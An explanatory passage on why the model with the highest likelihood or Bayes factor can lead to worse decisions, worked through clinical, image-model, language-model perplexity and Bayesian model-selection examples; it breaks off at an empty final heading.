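# When a model wins on likelihood by predicting details that do not matter to the decision

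## Likelihood, model choice and decisions

Likelihood is the probability that a statistical model gives to observed data. Choosing the model or parameter values that maximize it is the most popular way to estimate probability distributions, and *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) calls this method arguably the foundation of classical statistical inference. But people usually want a model to help them make a decision, such as whether to treat a patient or warn a town about a flood. Likelihood depends on everything the model predicts about the data, including details that don't affect the decision, so the model with the highest likelihood can lead to worse decisions than another model would.

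The same difficulty arises when developers train AI systems on human judgements. A preference label records which of two responses an annotator preferred. A reward model learns to predict these labels, and developers use its scores to rank responses or to train another AI model. Developers usually fit reward models by maximising likelihood, but they want scores that lead to good choices among responses.

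### The log score

Suppose 30 per cent of the patients who come to a clinic with a certain complaint have a bacterial infection, but nobody at the clinic knows this figure. Model A gives every new patient a 15 per cent chance of infection, and model B gives 60 per cent. The probabilities a model gives to outcomes not yet seen are called its predictive distribution. Real models have parameters that must be estimated, and a Bayesian statistician gets the predictive distribution by averaging the model's predictions over all parameter values, weighting each value by its probability given the data so far.

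The log score of a model is the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, measured in nats if the logarithm is natural. If the next patient turns out to be infected, A scores ln 0.15, or −1.90 nats, and B scores −0.51. If the patient is not infected, A scores −0.16 and B −0.92. Higher scores are better, and a model that gave probability 1 to what happened would score zero. Waghmare and Ziegel, like much of the recent literature, flip the sign and treat the score as a penalty. The probabilities of independent observations multiply, so their logarithms add, and the sum of the log scores over a data set is the log likelihood.

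Statisticians call a scoring rule proper if reporting one's true probabilities always gives the best expected score. A rule that rewards a model with the probability itself, rather than its logarithm, is not proper. Suppose a forecaster at the clinic knows that the true infection rate is 30 per cent and reports a probability p. Her expected reward is 0.3p + 0.7(1 − p), which is largest at p = 0, so she does best by reporting that nobody is ever infected. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) reviews a large family of proper rules, including the log score.

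The log score differs from the rest of that family in being local, meaning that it depends only on the probability the model gave to the outcome that occurred, not on how it spread the rest. *Principles of Bayesian Inference using General Divergence Criteria* (2018) recounts the argument of the statisticians Bernardo and Smith that a score for predictions should be both proper and local, which leaves only the logarithm. Gneiting and Raftery think it debatable whether locality is desirable, and note that atmospheric scientists have preferred scores that give some credit for probability placed near the outcome.

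Averaged over what might happen, the log score splits into two parts. Write q for the true distribution and p for the model's. Then

expected log score of p = expected log score of q − KL(q, p),

where KL(q, p), the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence, is the sum over outcomes of q × ln(q/p). The first term on the right is what a forecaster would earn by knowing the true probabilities. It is the same whichever model is under test, so it acts as a constant. The KL divergence is the expected log score lost by predicting with p when q is true, and it is zero only when the two distributions match. At the clinic the constant is −0.611 nats per patient. Model A can expect −0.683 and model B −0.795, so their KL divergences from the truth are 0.072 and 0.184. On this measure A is clearly the better model.

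### Three ways to choose by it

The true distribution is unknown in practice, so nobody can compute these expectations directly. Statisticians estimate them, or something close to them, from data.

Maximum likelihood, the simplest method, chooses the parameter values with the highest total log score on the observed data, which guards against choosing values that fit the data poorly. If the model can express the true distribution, then under suitable conditions the estimate converges on it as data accumulate. Often the model is misspecified, meaning that no setting of its parameters matches the true distribution. Shalizi, reviewing a monograph by the econometrician Halbert White, says the most one can then ask for is convergence to the best available approximation, as measured by KL divergence.

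Choosing between models by maximum likelihood has a well-known weakness, because a more flexible model nearly always has some setting that fits at least as well. A table in *Bayes Factors, Relations to Minimum Description Length, and Overlapping Model Classes* (Shiffrin, Chandramouli and Grünwald) illustrates this with an experiment that has two successes in ten trials. A narrow model allows the chance of success to be 0, 0.1 or 0.2, while a broad one allows all eleven values from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. The two models tie on maximum likelihood because both contain the best-fitting value, 0.2, which gives two successes in ten a probability of 0.302.

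The Bayes factor breaks the tie. It is the ratio of the average probabilities the two models gave the data, with each parameter value weighted by its prior, the weight it had before the data came in. Raftery (1996) defines it equivalently as the factor by which the data change the odds between the two models. With equal weights on all the values, the narrow model gave two successes an average probability of 0.165 and the broad one 0.082, because the broad model also gave weight to values such as 0.8 and 0.9, which predicted quite different results. The Bayes factor is therefore about 2 in favour of the narrow model. (Shiffrin and colleagues prefer to remove the shared values from the broad model before comparing, which raises the factor to about 3.2.) The Bayes factor thus penalises flexibility that the data did not require, which MacKay (2003) describes as Occam's razor in quantitative form.

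That protection depends on the prior. Fong and Holmes (2019), in *On the marginal likelihood and cross-validation*, point out that the logarithm of the averaged probability is a sum of log scores, one for each observation as predicted from those before it. The earliest predictions rest on almost no data, so their scores mostly reflect how well the analyst chose the prior. Fong and Holmes simulated 100 points around a sloping straight line and compared the correct model with one that had no slope. With a moderate prior on the slope (variance 1), the correct model led by 2.6 nats. When they widened the prior to a variance of 10,000 and kept the same data, the model with no slope led by 2.0 nats.

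In cross-validation, the analyst hides part of the data, fits the model to the rest, and records the log score on the hidden part, repeating this until every observation has been hidden once. Hiding one observation at a time is called leave-one-out cross-validation; splitting the data into ten parts is a common compromise that needs less computation. Cross-validation guards against overfitting, where a model fits the accidents of one sample. Vehtari, Gelman and Gabry (2015), in *Practical Bayesian model evaluation using leave-one-out cross-validation and WAIC*, note that the log score on the data used for fitting overstates how well the model will predict new data. The held-out score largely removes that bias for a single model, but it is noisy when data are scarce. Piironen and Vehtari (2015), in *Comparison of Bayesian predictive methods for model selection*, found that an analyst who compares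 many candidates this way may choose one that scored well mostly by luck, and whose score therefore overstates how well it will predict.

Bayes factors and cross-validation are closely related. Fong and Holmes prove that the log of the averaged probability in a Bayes factor equals the sum of cross-validated log scores over every possible size of hidden set, from one observation to all of them. In their straight-line example, training the models on a tenth of the data before scoring began was enough to make the correct model score highest again, even with the very wide prior.

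The clinic's case is simpler because models A and B have no parameters to estimate. The log Bayes factor is therefore the difference between their total log scores, and hiding data from the models does not change those scores. Model A scores 0.112 nats per patient higher than model B on average. Over 1,000 patients that comes to about 112 nats, or a Bayes factor of roughly 10 to the power 48. The clinic would almost certainly pick A by any of the three methods.

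### Acting on a model

The doctor's problem involves two actions, treating now or waiting, and a utility, which is a number for how good an outcome is given the action taken. Suppose treatment always works but its side effects reduce utility by 10 units, while an untreated infection reduces it by 50.

| | Patient infected | Patient not infected |
|---|---|---|
| Treat | −10 | −10 |
| Wait | −50 | 0 |

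The best action under a model is the one with the highest expected utility, calculated using the model's probabilities. If the probability of infection is p, treating has an expected utility of −10 and waiting has −50p, so the doctor should treat whenever p is above 0.2. This cutoff is the utility lost by treating divided by the loss that treatment prevents, which Gneiting and Raftery call the cost-loss ratio. Choosing between two actions only requires knowing whether the forecast probability is above or below that ratio.

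Under the true infection rate of 30 per cent, treating has an expected utility of −10 and waiting −15. A doctor who trusts model A puts the probability of infection at 15 per cent, which is below the 20 per cent cutoff, so she waits. Her regret, the expected utility lost by acting on a model instead of on the true probabilities, is 5 units per patient. A doctor who trusts model B puts the probability at 60 per cent and treats, so her regret is zero. Model B greatly overestimates how common infection is, but this does not change the decision because the true rate is also above the cutoff. Relying on model A leaves every patient untreated, even though it won on likelihood by 112 nats.

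Which model gives better advice depends on how harmful the treatment is. Suppose the only treatment available has worse side effects, equivalent to a loss of 25 units instead of 10. The cutoff moves to 0.5, and at a true rate of 30 per cent the doctor should wait. Now model A gives the right advice, and model B has a regret of 10 units per patient. The patients and forecasts have not changed, so every log score and the Bayes factor stay the same.

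KL divergence and regret are nonetheless the same kind of quantity. *Proper local scoring rules* (2011) points out that any decision problem generates a proper scoring rule, which scores a forecast by the utility of the action that looks best under that forecast. The rule is proper because acting on the true probabilities is, on average, at least as good as acting on any others. The expected score lost under this rule is regret, just as the expected score lost under the log score is KL divergence. Conversely, Bernardo and Smith treated quoting a probability distribution as itself a decision, with the scoring rule as its utility. Likelihood is thus the right criterion for someone whose whole job is to state probabilities and whose utility is the log score, but the doctor has a different job.

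If one of the candidates is exactly right, the choice between likelihood and regret doesn't matter in the long run. A model that gave the true probability of 30 per cent would have zero KL divergence and zero regret at either cutoff. When all the candidates are imperfect, Waghmare and Ziegel stress that different proper scoring rules can rank them differently even with infinite data. Gneiting and Raftery give an example from weather forecasting. They took 16,015 records of sea-level pressure in the Pacific Northwest, each with five runs of a weather model, and turned each set of runs into a bell-shaped forecast centred on its average. The spread of the runs was known to be too narrow, so they only had to choose how much to widen it. The log score was best when the spread was multiplied by 2.41. The continuous ranked probability score, a proper rule that, unlike the log score, gives credit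 for near misses, was best at 1.62.

Models are also usually imperfect. *Choosing models*, a chapter of the textbook *Decision Theory*, opens with the statistician George Box's remark that "all models are wrong but some models are useful", and concludes that the goals of the modelling should set the criteria. Statisticians who use the log score by default tend to accept this. Piironen and Vehtari write that other utility functions could replace the log score and that the right one may depend on the application, which is the idea behind choosing models by the expected utility of the decisions they lead to. Shiffrin and colleagues list utility in applications among the many goals of modelling, along with prediction and simplicity, and say that no method can meet them all at once.

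Ranking models by log score doesn't involve a utility, but choosing an action requires both a model's probabilities and a utility. The model that ranks first may therefore not be the best one to act on. In the clinic example, both models forecast only infection, which was what the doctor needed to know. Most models forecast much more than the decision requires, and the log score counts all of it.

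## How irrelevant detail raises likelihood and reverses the ranking

*More accurate models can be worse*, an essay about AI agents that choose actions using a separately trained model of the world, describes a tourist in a large city with a map of its restaurants and sights. A thief replaces the map with a register of where every resident lives. When the tourist complains, the thief answers that the register holds much more accurate information about the city. The thief's claim is reasonable if accuracy is measured by the log score.

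Suppose the city has 100,000 addresses and a million residents. Someone with no information, who spreads probability evenly over the addresses, scores −11.5 nats for each resident or restaurant she has to locate. The register raises that score to zero for every resident, a total gain of 11.5 million nats. If the map marks 500 places, its total gain is about 5,800 nats. The register's gain is 2,000 times larger, even though it doesn't help the tourist find a place to eat.

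One commenter on the essay objected that no model is the most accurate in the abstract, because accuracy depends on which questions the test contains. The commenter argued that the natural test is the set of questions the tourist will ask, and the map easily wins on those. The essay's author replied that machine-learning researchers usually measure accuracy by how well a model predicts a sample of data. The commenter described a good test, but the author is right about common practice. A sample contains facts in the proportions in which somebody recorded them, and those proportions may have little to do with how useful the facts are.

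A more detailed model can be worse even when we want one that serves many goals. In the essay's second story, the thief locks the tourist in a room with a machine that kills anyone who enters the wrong password at the door. He then offers a library about the room in exchange for the register, and the tourist accepts, hoping to get out. The library describes the machine's saws and poisons in detail, but not the password, which was in the register. Almost any goal requires getting out alive, so the library is the worse model for almost all of them, although it contains more information.

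### What makes a detail irrelevant

A detail is decision-irrelevant if predicting it cannot improve the choice of action. This can happen because the utility does not depend on part of the data, or because a forecast becomes more precise without changing which action looks best.

Suppose each observation has two parts, d and s, and the utility u of an action a depends only on d. Then d is the target, the quantity the decision depends on. Under a model p, the expected utility of a is

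Σ p(d, s) × u(a, d) = Σ p(d) × u(a, d),

where the sum on the left runs over every combination of d and s, and the sum on the right over d alone. Adding up the probabilities of the different values of s removes s from the calculation. Two models that give the same probabilities to d therefore recommend the same action, however much they disagree about s.

Sometimes a doctor sees s, such as a blood test result, before she acts, and s carries information about d. She should then use the probability of d given s, and the result can be vital to her diagnosis even if nobody could have predicted it. But she still has no use for the probability of s itself, because she has already seen s.

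Extra precision about d can be useless too, because a doctor deciding whether to treat only needs to know which side of the cutoff the true probability is on. Su (2020), in *Model Selection in Utility-Maximizing Binary Prediction*, building on work by the economists Elliott and Lieli, gives a general formula for the cutoff, which in the doctor's case comes to

cutoff = H / (H + B),

where H is the utility lost by treating a patient who doesn't need it and B is the utility gained by treating one who does. In the infection example H was 10 and B was 40.

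A forecast on the correct side of the cutoff has zero regret. A forecast on the wrong side has a regret of (H + B) × |q − cutoff|, where q is the true probability. With q at 0.3, that is 50 × 0.1, or the 5 units per patient that the clinic lost by using model A. The forecast doesn't appear in the formula, so among forecasts on the same side of the cutoff, a more accurate one is no better for the patient.

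### A model of the patient and a model of the clerk

At another clinic, half the patients show a certain clinical sign. Ninety per cent of those patients need treatment, compared with 10 per cent of the rest. Each patient's record contains one of four administrative codes, which have nothing to do with anyone's health. Four clerks share the work of entering the codes equally. Each clerk has her own usual code, which she enters 97 per cent of the time, and she enters each of the other three 1 per cent of the time. We assume the records are correct about who needed treatment, so this example doesn't involve the separate problem of labels that differ from the target.

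Two new models, again called A and B, each predict one of the two outcomes well. Model A uses the clinical sign and gives the correct probability of needing treatment, 0.9 or 0.1, but it ignores which clerk was on duty and gives each code a probability of 0.25. Model B uses the clerk's identity and gives the correct probability for each code, but it ignores the clinical sign and gives every patient a 0.5 probability of needing treatment.

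Write d for the need for treatment and s for the code. By the chain rule of probability, the log score of a whole record splits into two terms:

log p(d, s) = log p(d) + log p(s | d).

The first term scores the forecast of d, and the second scores the forecast of s once d is known. Here neither model links the codes to patients' health, so the second term is simply log p(s). The expected scores per patient, in nats, are:

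| | Need for treatment | Code | Whole record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | −0.325 | −1.386 | −1.711 |
| Model B | −0.693 | −0.168 | −0.861 |

Model A predicts the need for treatment better by 0.368 nats per patient, but model B predicts the code better by 1.219. Over 100 patients, B's expected lead is about 85 nats, a Bayes factor of roughly 10 to the power 37. The clerks' habits are real and will continue, so B would also have the higher likelihood on records hidden from both models.

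Suppose treating a patient needlessly is as bad as failing to treat one in need, so the cutoff is 0.5. A doctor who follows model A treats the patients who have the sign and makes the wrong decision for 10 per cent of patients. Model B gives her no way to tell patients apart, so she is wrong about half the time whether she treats everyone, treats no one or tosses a coin.

Improving model A's medical forecasts wouldn't be enough to change the ranking. If A predicted who needed treatment with certainty and without error, it would score zero on that part of the record. But it would still score −1.386 on the code, which leaves it 0.525 nats per patient behind a model that uses no information about the patients.

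Irrelevant detail can outweigh a yes-or-no target in the likelihood because the target's contribution is limited. A model that gives every patient a probability of 0.5 scores only ln 2, or 0.693 nats, per patient worse than one that predicts every outcome perfectly. The irrelevant part of the record has no such limit, because more fields can always be added. If the clerks also filled in a second four-valued field with the same regularity, and model A again treated its values as equally likely, B's lead would grow by another 1.219 nats per patient.

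### Classifiers that learn to describe their inputs

Friedman, Geiger and Goldszmidt (1997) ran into this problem in *Bayesian Network Classifiers* while trying to improve a simple method called naive Bayes. A classifier uses a case's attributes to assign it to a class. For example, it might judge whether a loan is risky from the applicant's age, education and income. Naive Bayes assumes that the attributes are unrelated to each other within each class. This is clearly false for these three, yet the method often classifies well.

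Friedman and colleagues expected a more realistic model to do better. They used Bayesian networks, which specify which variables depend directly on which others and give the probabilities for each. They searched for the network with the highest log likelihood after subtracting a penalty for the number of parameters.

They compared the two methods on 25 data sets. The networks classified significantly better than naive Bayes on six and significantly worse on another six. All the data sets on which they did poorly had more than 15 attributes. Friedman and colleagues traced the failures to the chain rule. With c for the class and a for all the attributes together,

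log p(c, a) = log p(c | a) + log p(a).

Only the first term affects the classification, because the classifier takes the attributes as input and predicts only the class. But the second term grows with the number of attributes, while the first stays about the same size.

Soybean-large, one of the two data sets with the worst results, has 19 classes and 35 attributes. A model that gave all the classes equal probability would lose ln 19, or 2.9 nats per case, compared with a perfect classifier. If each attribute had only two values, a model that gave both values equal probability would lose 24 nats per case compared with perfect prediction of the attributes. Recovering an eighth of those 24 nats, by describing how the attributes vary together, would raise the likelihood more than going from equal class probabilities to perfect classification. The network that the search selected used only five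 of the 35 attributes to predict the class.

The parameter penalty also contributed to that result. Linking another attribute directly to a class variable with 19 values requires many extra parameters, and Friedman and colleagues say that the penalty made the search less likely to add links that were crucial for classification. The experiment therefore shows what happens when analysts choose a model by penalised likelihood on limited data, as they often do, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the attribute term.

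An obvious remedy is to score only the conditional log likelihood, log p(c | a). Friedman and colleagues thought this should produce the best classifier but could not find an efficient way to do it. The ordinary log likelihood of a network splits into a separate term for each variable, so the best parameters are frequencies in the data. The conditional version doesn't generally split this way, so the search would have to run a new numerical optimisation for every candidate network.

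They instead required every attribute to depend directly on the class and allowed it to depend on at most one other attribute. Within that restricted family they could still maximise ordinary likelihood, and the resulting classifiers outperformed naive Bayes. Grossman and Domingos, in *Learning Bayesian Network Classifiers by Maximizing Conditional Likelihood*, later proposed choosing the network's structure by conditional likelihood but setting its parameters by ordinary likelihood.

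### Images and noise

Researchers who build models of images had a similar discussion about a decade ago. Such a model gives a probability to any possible image and can also generate new ones. Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015), in *A note on the evaluation of generative models*, describe how to ruin the generated images at almost no cost in likelihood. Start with a model p that scores very well on real photographs, and mix it with a source of random noise q:

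0.01 × p + 0.99 × q.

The mixture generates noise 99 times out of 100. But it gives any photograph at least a hundredth of the probability that p does, so its log score is lower by at most ln 100, or 4.61 nats. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32-by-32-pixel photographs, the log scores of different models can differ by thousands of nats. The mixture could therefore outscore a rival whose images all look realistic.

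Someone who wants pictures cares a great deal whether 1 per cent or 100 per cent of them are usable, but that difference changes the log score by only 4.61 nats. Models differ by thousands of nats because some predict individual pixel values more accurately than others. Theis and colleagues also point out that a model that stores enough training photographs and reproduces them with imperceptible changes generates convincing images but has a very poor log score on new photographs.

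Theis and colleagues show that the noisy mixture may still work very well for recognising what a photograph contains. A real photograph is so much more probable under p than under q that the noise component has almost no influence on the classification, despite its 99 per cent share. How often the model generates noise is therefore irrelevant to classification, although it is decisive when the model is used to make pictures.

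### Perplexity and the tokens that matter

Language models predict text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers often evaluate them by perplexity, the exponential of minus the average log score per token. A perplexity of 1 means perfect prediction. If two models divide the same text into the same tokens, the one with the lower perplexity has the higher likelihood.

Many developers have cited low perplexity on very long documents as evidence that their models can handle them. Fang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that this is poor evidence in *What is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-context Language Modeling?* In one of their tests, a model reads a long list of labelled lines and has to report the number on one of them. The standard answer mostly repeats the wording of the question and then gives the number. Even a model that cannot use long documents can predict the repeated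 wording, so only the tokens of the number show whether it found the right line. Fang and colleagues varied the length of the list for two models and measured perplexity on the number separately from perplexity on the other words. Perplexity on the number closely tracked accuracy, while perplexity on the other words had almost no relation to it.

The important tokens in ordinary documents aren't marked, so Fang and colleagues had a strong language model predict each token twice, once from all the preceding text and once from only a short stretch of it, such as the last 64 tokens. If the longer text greatly improved the prediction, the token probably depended on something far back. They excluded tokens that remained hard to predict even with the full text. On the list-reading test, these two rules identified the answer tokens with 98.2 per cent accuracy.

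Fang and colleagues compared several language models on a collection of government reports and on LongBench, a set of tasks that require reading long documents. Fewer than 10 per cent of the tokens in the reports depended strongly on distant text. Perplexity over all the tokens had almost no correlation with LongBench scores. Perplexity over only the tokens that depended strongly on distant text had a correlation of −0.96, so models with lower perplexity on those tokens tended to do better on the tasks.

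Qiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures*, used the same measure to compare seven language model designs. In one, every layer could use all the earlier text. The other six alternated such layers with ones that need less computation, some of which could use only a fixed window of recent tokens. The seven designs had almost identical average log scores on general text throughout training. But early in training they differed widely on tokens that depend on distant text, and the design with the largest window, 2,048 tokens, did worst.

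Qiao and colleagues explain that a large window contains enough nearby text to predict most tokens, so training does little to teach the other layers to retrieve distant information. The gaps shrank with further training, but a developer limited to a short training run would still want to know about them, and the overall log score would not have revealed them.

The tokens that matter depend on the task, so Fang and colleagues' measure isn't a better score for every purpose. *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) tested it on different ways of writing out the steps of a solution, none of which involved long documents. Two versions of the measure had rank correlations of 0.60 and 0.62 with the approaches' effectiveness, compared with 0.82 for ordinary perplexity. To avoid dropping tokens that matter, evaluators need to know what the model is for.

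Even short texts contain detail that can distort the comparison. *Is my model perplexed for the right reason?* (2026) compares pairs of sentences that differ in a few pivotal words, and measures how much of the difference in perplexity comes from those words. The pivotal words sometimes accounted for all of the difference on one task, but for at most half on a task about stereotypes, where full stops contributed to the difference in every model tested. *Can Perplexity Serve as a Cognitive Signal for Code Understandability?* (2026) reports that a small number of extreme values dominates the perplexity of computer code, and that many of these may only reflect rare words. For example, an unusual variable name can be hard to predict without making the program hard to understand.

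Averaging can also hide a complete failure. In *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) study models that have to copy a string of zeros and ones. Their proof covers most current language models when they always output the most probable token. If such a model can confidently copy one pattern at every length, then once the pattern is long enough, the model will miscopy another string that differs from it by a single bit. The two inputs are so similar that the model gives nearly the same probabilities for both, so it outputs the original pattern in both cases.

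The error hardly affects perplexity, because only one token is wrong. If a model gives the changed bit in a string of 1,000 a probability of 0.001 and every other bit 0.999, its perplexity is 1.008, which is almost perfect, but a password copied with one such error would be useless. Veličković and colleagues found the predicted pattern in a small model they trained to copy and, with more noise, in Google's Gemma 3 4B.

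### Precision that never changes the action

Fang and colleagues attribute the failure of perplexity to which tokens are scored, and they defend the log score itself. Scoring only what matters fixes the ranking in the clerk example, because model A predicts the need for treatment better than model B. But a model can still win on irrelevant detail when only the target is scored.

Suppose a doctor treats anyone whose probability of needing treatment is above 0.5. Half her patients are low-risk, with a true probability of 0.001, and half are borderline, with a true probability of 0.55. Two models, C and D, forecast only the need for treatment.

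| | Low-risk patients | Borderline patients |
|---|---|---|
| True probability | 0.001 | 0.55 |
| Model C's forecast | 0.05 | 0.55 |
| Model D's forecast | 0.001 | 0.45 |
| Expected log score of C | −0.054 | −0.688 |
| Expected log score of D | −0.008 | −0.708 |

Model C predicts the borderline patients' risk exactly but overstates the low-risk patients' risk by a factor of fifty. Model D predicts the low-risk patients' risk exactly but understates the borderline patients' risk by ten percentage points. D scores 0.046 nats higher than C on each low-risk patient and 0.020 nats lower on each borderline one, so on average it leads by 0.013 nats per patient. After 1,000 patients, its expected lead is 13 nats, a Bayes factor of about 500,000.

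Neither model would lead the doctor to treat a low-risk patient, so D's greater accuracy there doesn't affect care. Among 500 borderline patients, 275 need treatment and 225 don't. A doctor using C treats all 500 and makes 225 wrong decisions, while a doctor using D treats none and makes 275. Model D therefore causes 50 more errors per 1,000 patients, despite its higher likelihood. The log score is especially sensitive to errors in probabilities close to 0 or 1, which is why D gains so much from the low-risk group.

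D's precision would be useful for a different decision. If the treatment were so safe that the cutoff fell to 0.02, a doctor using C would needlessly treat all the low-risk patients, while one using D would correctly treat only the borderline patients. As with the noisy image model, whether the detail is irrelevant depends on what someone wants to do.

Veličković and colleagues find a related weakness in perplexity even when a model produces only one answer. They consider a model that answers yes-or-no questions, always with the same confidence, and is right a fixed share of the time. If a is that share and g is the probability the model gives to its chosen answer, its expected log score is

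a × ln g + (1 − a) × ln(1 − g).

A model that is right half the time, no better than chance, and always 60 per cent confident has an expected log-likelihood of −0.714 per prediction. A second model that is right 70 per cent of the time but always 90 per cent confident scores −0.765. The first model wins on likelihood, and would still win unless the second were right at least about 72 per cent of the time. The second model is overconfident, so its lower score is a fair warning to someone who plans to bet according to its probabilities. But someone who only needs to pick the more probable answer will be right more often with the second model.

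Extra confidence can also make up for worse answers. A model that is right 80 per cent of the time but only 60 per cent confident scores −0.592. A rival that is right 74 per cent of the time and 80 per cent confident scores −0.584, so it wins on likelihood even though it gives more wrong answers.

To see how often such reversals happen in practice, Veličković and colleagues trained a small language model to say whether a string of bits contains an odd or even number of ones. They trained it on strings of up to 16 bits and saved a copy every 100 training steps. On new strings of similar length, copies with lower perplexity (higher likelihood) generally gave better answers, with a correlation of −0.94 between log perplexity and a standard measure of accuracy.

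On strings of 128 bits, perplexity correlated positively with accuracy, so copies with lower perplexity tended to give worse answers. The most accurate copy had one of the worst perplexities because it was also among the most confident, and the log score penalized its mistakes heavily. This was one small model on an artificial task, so the result is weak evidence of how common such reversals are in larger systems. But the copies differed only in how long they had trained, and developers routinely choose among saved copies like these. A developer who chose by likelihood on the longer strings would have rejected the most accurate copy.

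## Why more data does not remove the problem, and when a better fit does guarantee better decisions

Analysts often collect more data when a comparison is doubtful. This reduces overfitting, but it would not have changed the outcome in the clerk example or in the choice between models C and D.

### Irrelevant detail is not overfitting

Cross-validation exposes overfitted details because they do not recur in new data. Details that are irrelevant to the decision, like the clerks' habits, do recur, so a model that describes them also does better in cross-validation.

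*When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?* (Oelrich, Ding and colleagues, 2020) mentions a case from central banking. Economists had given a model of an open economy a single score for how well it forecast several variables. Errors in forecasting employment accounted for almost the whole score, although employment is one of the variables that matter least to a central bank. Guarding against overfitting would not have helped, because the economists were already scoring the model on new data.

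Penalties for complexity don't solve the problem either. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which approximates the log Bayes factor in large samples, subtracts (k/2) × ln n from a model's log likelihood, where k is the number of parameters and n the number of cases. Suppose describing an irrelevant detail takes ten extra parameters and raises the log likelihood by 0.01 nats per case. The gain grows in proportion to n, while the added penalty, 5 × ln n, grows much more slowly, so with enough cases BIC favors the model that describes the detail.

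| Cases | Gain in log likelihood | BIC penalty | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 34.5 | −24.5 |
| 4,170 | 41.7 | 41.7 | 0 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 46.1 | 53.9 |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 57.6 | 942.4 |

An analyst who uses BIC would leave the detail out at 1,000 cases and include it at 10,000. The table leaves out the gain from fitting noise, which for ten extra parameters averages about 5 nats at any sample size. If the parameters described nothing real, that would be their whole average gain, and BIC's penalty would exceed it in any sample of three or more cases. As the sample grows, BIC therefore becomes more likely to exclude parameters that fit only noise, but also more likely to include real detail that doesn't matter to the decision.

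Cross-validation favors the model with the extra detail at a smaller sample size. Errors in estimating ten parameters reduce the log likelihood by roughly 5/n nats per new case. With 1,000 cases that loss is 0.005 nats, and the average gain from the detail is twice as large. Kelter (2020), in *Bayesian model selection in the M-open setting*, notes that for ordinary regression, leave-one-out cross-validation agrees in large samples with another criterion, AIC. The AIC penalty is one nat per parameter, regardless of the number of cases.

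Neither penalty depends on whether the detail is useful. Correcting model D's forecast for borderline patients from 0.45 to 0.55 would also raise the average log-likelihood across all patients by 0.01 nats, and it would prevent 50 wrong decisions per 1,000 patients. If that correction took ten parameters, an analyst using BIC with 1,000 cases would reject it too.

### Bayesian selection when every model is wrong

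Bayesian model selection gives each model a posterior probability based on its prior probability and how well it predicted the data. If one of the candidates is true, its posterior probability approaches 1 as data accumulate. If they are all misspecified, the probability generally moves to the one with the smallest KL divergence from the truth. The blog post *Comments on Limitations of Bayesian Leave-One-Out Cross-Validation for Model Selection* points out that this model can still be arbitrarily far from the truth. In the clerk example, the model with the smallest divergence is model B, which ignores the patients' health, so more data only makes the analyst more certain of the wrong model for the doctor.

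Bayesian model comparison can also give near-certainty to one of two equally wrong models. Yang and Zhu (2018), in *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, illustrate this with a fair coin and two models, one giving heads a probability of 0.4 and the other 0.6. After many tosses, one model nearly always has a posterior probability close to 1, rather than each having about a half. With 1,000 tosses, the posterior probabilities stay between 1 and 99 per cent in only 27 per cent of data sets, and with a million tosses in less than 1 per cent. This happens because the log Bayes factor depends on the difference between the numbers of heads and tails, and the typical size of that difference grows with the number of tosses, even though the coin is fair.

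Yang and Zhu then replace the 0.4 model with one that gives heads a probability of 0.42, slightly closer to the truth than 0.6. The 0.42 model wins in the long run, but they write that the method "becomes overconfident before it becomes reliable." With 1,000 tosses, the 0.6 model still gets a posterior probability above 99 per cent in 14.8 per cent of data sets.

Even when Bayesian selection becomes reliable, it may not help with a decision. Suppose a ticket costs 45 cents and pays a dollar if the coin lands heads. The coin lands heads half the time, so buying the ticket gains 5 cents on average. Someone who trusts the 0.6 model would buy it. But with enough tosses, Bayesian selection will almost certainly settle on the 0.42 model, and someone who trusts that model would wrongly decline the ticket because they would value it at only 42 cents.

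Yang and Zhu tried to explain why biologists who reconstruct evolutionary trees from DNA often get posterior probabilities close to 100 per cent, sometimes for trees that contradict each other. They simulated DNA from four species and analysed it with an oversimplified model of how DNA changes. With 1,000 DNA sites, the analysis gave a wrong tree a probability above 99 per cent in 3.8 per cent of data sets. With 10,000 sites, this happened in 16.6 per cent. The analysis would eventually favour the true tree given enough data, but increasing the number of sites from 1,000 to 10,000 made confident errors more common.

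Oelrich and colleagues found similar overconfidence in published research. One study had compared nine versions of a widely used model of the economy and given one of them a posterior probability of 99 per cent. Oelrich and colleagues resampled the data 1,000 times and repeated the comparison. In 35 per cent of the resamples, one of the versions had a probability above 99 per cent, but five different versions won at least once.

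They also worked out that, for linear regression, the Bayes factor varies more from sample to sample when the models approximate the truth in very different ways, when they are flexible in ways they don't share, and when they assume less noise than there is.

Resampling can reveal this kind of overconfidence, but it would not help in the clerk example. There, model B's lead after 100 patients averages 85 nats with a standard deviation of only about 10, so B would win in almost every resample. We can be confident that B predicts the whole record better, but this does not establish that it leads to better decisions.

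### A good log score from bad models

In the coin and clerk examples, Bayesian selection at least ends up with the candidate closest to the truth. In *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, Grünwald and van Ommen (2017) describe a simulation where it fails to do so at realistic sample sizes. They simulated an outcome that depended on four predictors plus noise, and the candidate models had between 0 and 50 predictors. In half the data points, chosen at random, the predictors and the outcome were all exactly zero, with no noise. Every candidate wrongly assumed that the noise was equally large for all data points.

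The model with the correct four predictors was the best candidate by both KL divergence and squared error, the squared difference between the predicted and actual outcome. But as the sample grew, the method initially moved towards models with more predictors and much larger squared errors. It recovered only in very large samples, and needed more data when the largest model had 100 predictors instead of 50. Grünwald and van Ommen suspect it would never recover if there were no limit on the number of predictors, but they haven't proved this. When they made the noise equal everywhere, the method worked very well.

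The log score did not reveal the problem. A Bayesian prediction averages over many models, and for roughly the first 100 cases this average had a better total log score than the best single candidate. The average was very precise for the noiseless cases and less precise for the others, which no single candidate could be. The extra precision earned a high log score in the noiseless cases, while the predictions for the others were poor.

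Grünwald and van Ommen propose raising the likelihood to a power below 1, so that the data count for less relative to the prior. They choose the power by testing how well individual models drawn from the posterior predict each new observation, instead of testing their averaged prediction. In their experiments, this did almost as well as the standard method when the models were correct, and far better when they weren't. The method helps the analyst find the candidate with the smallest KL divergence, but they acknowledge that this candidate may still not be the best one for the task.

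### When a better fit is enough

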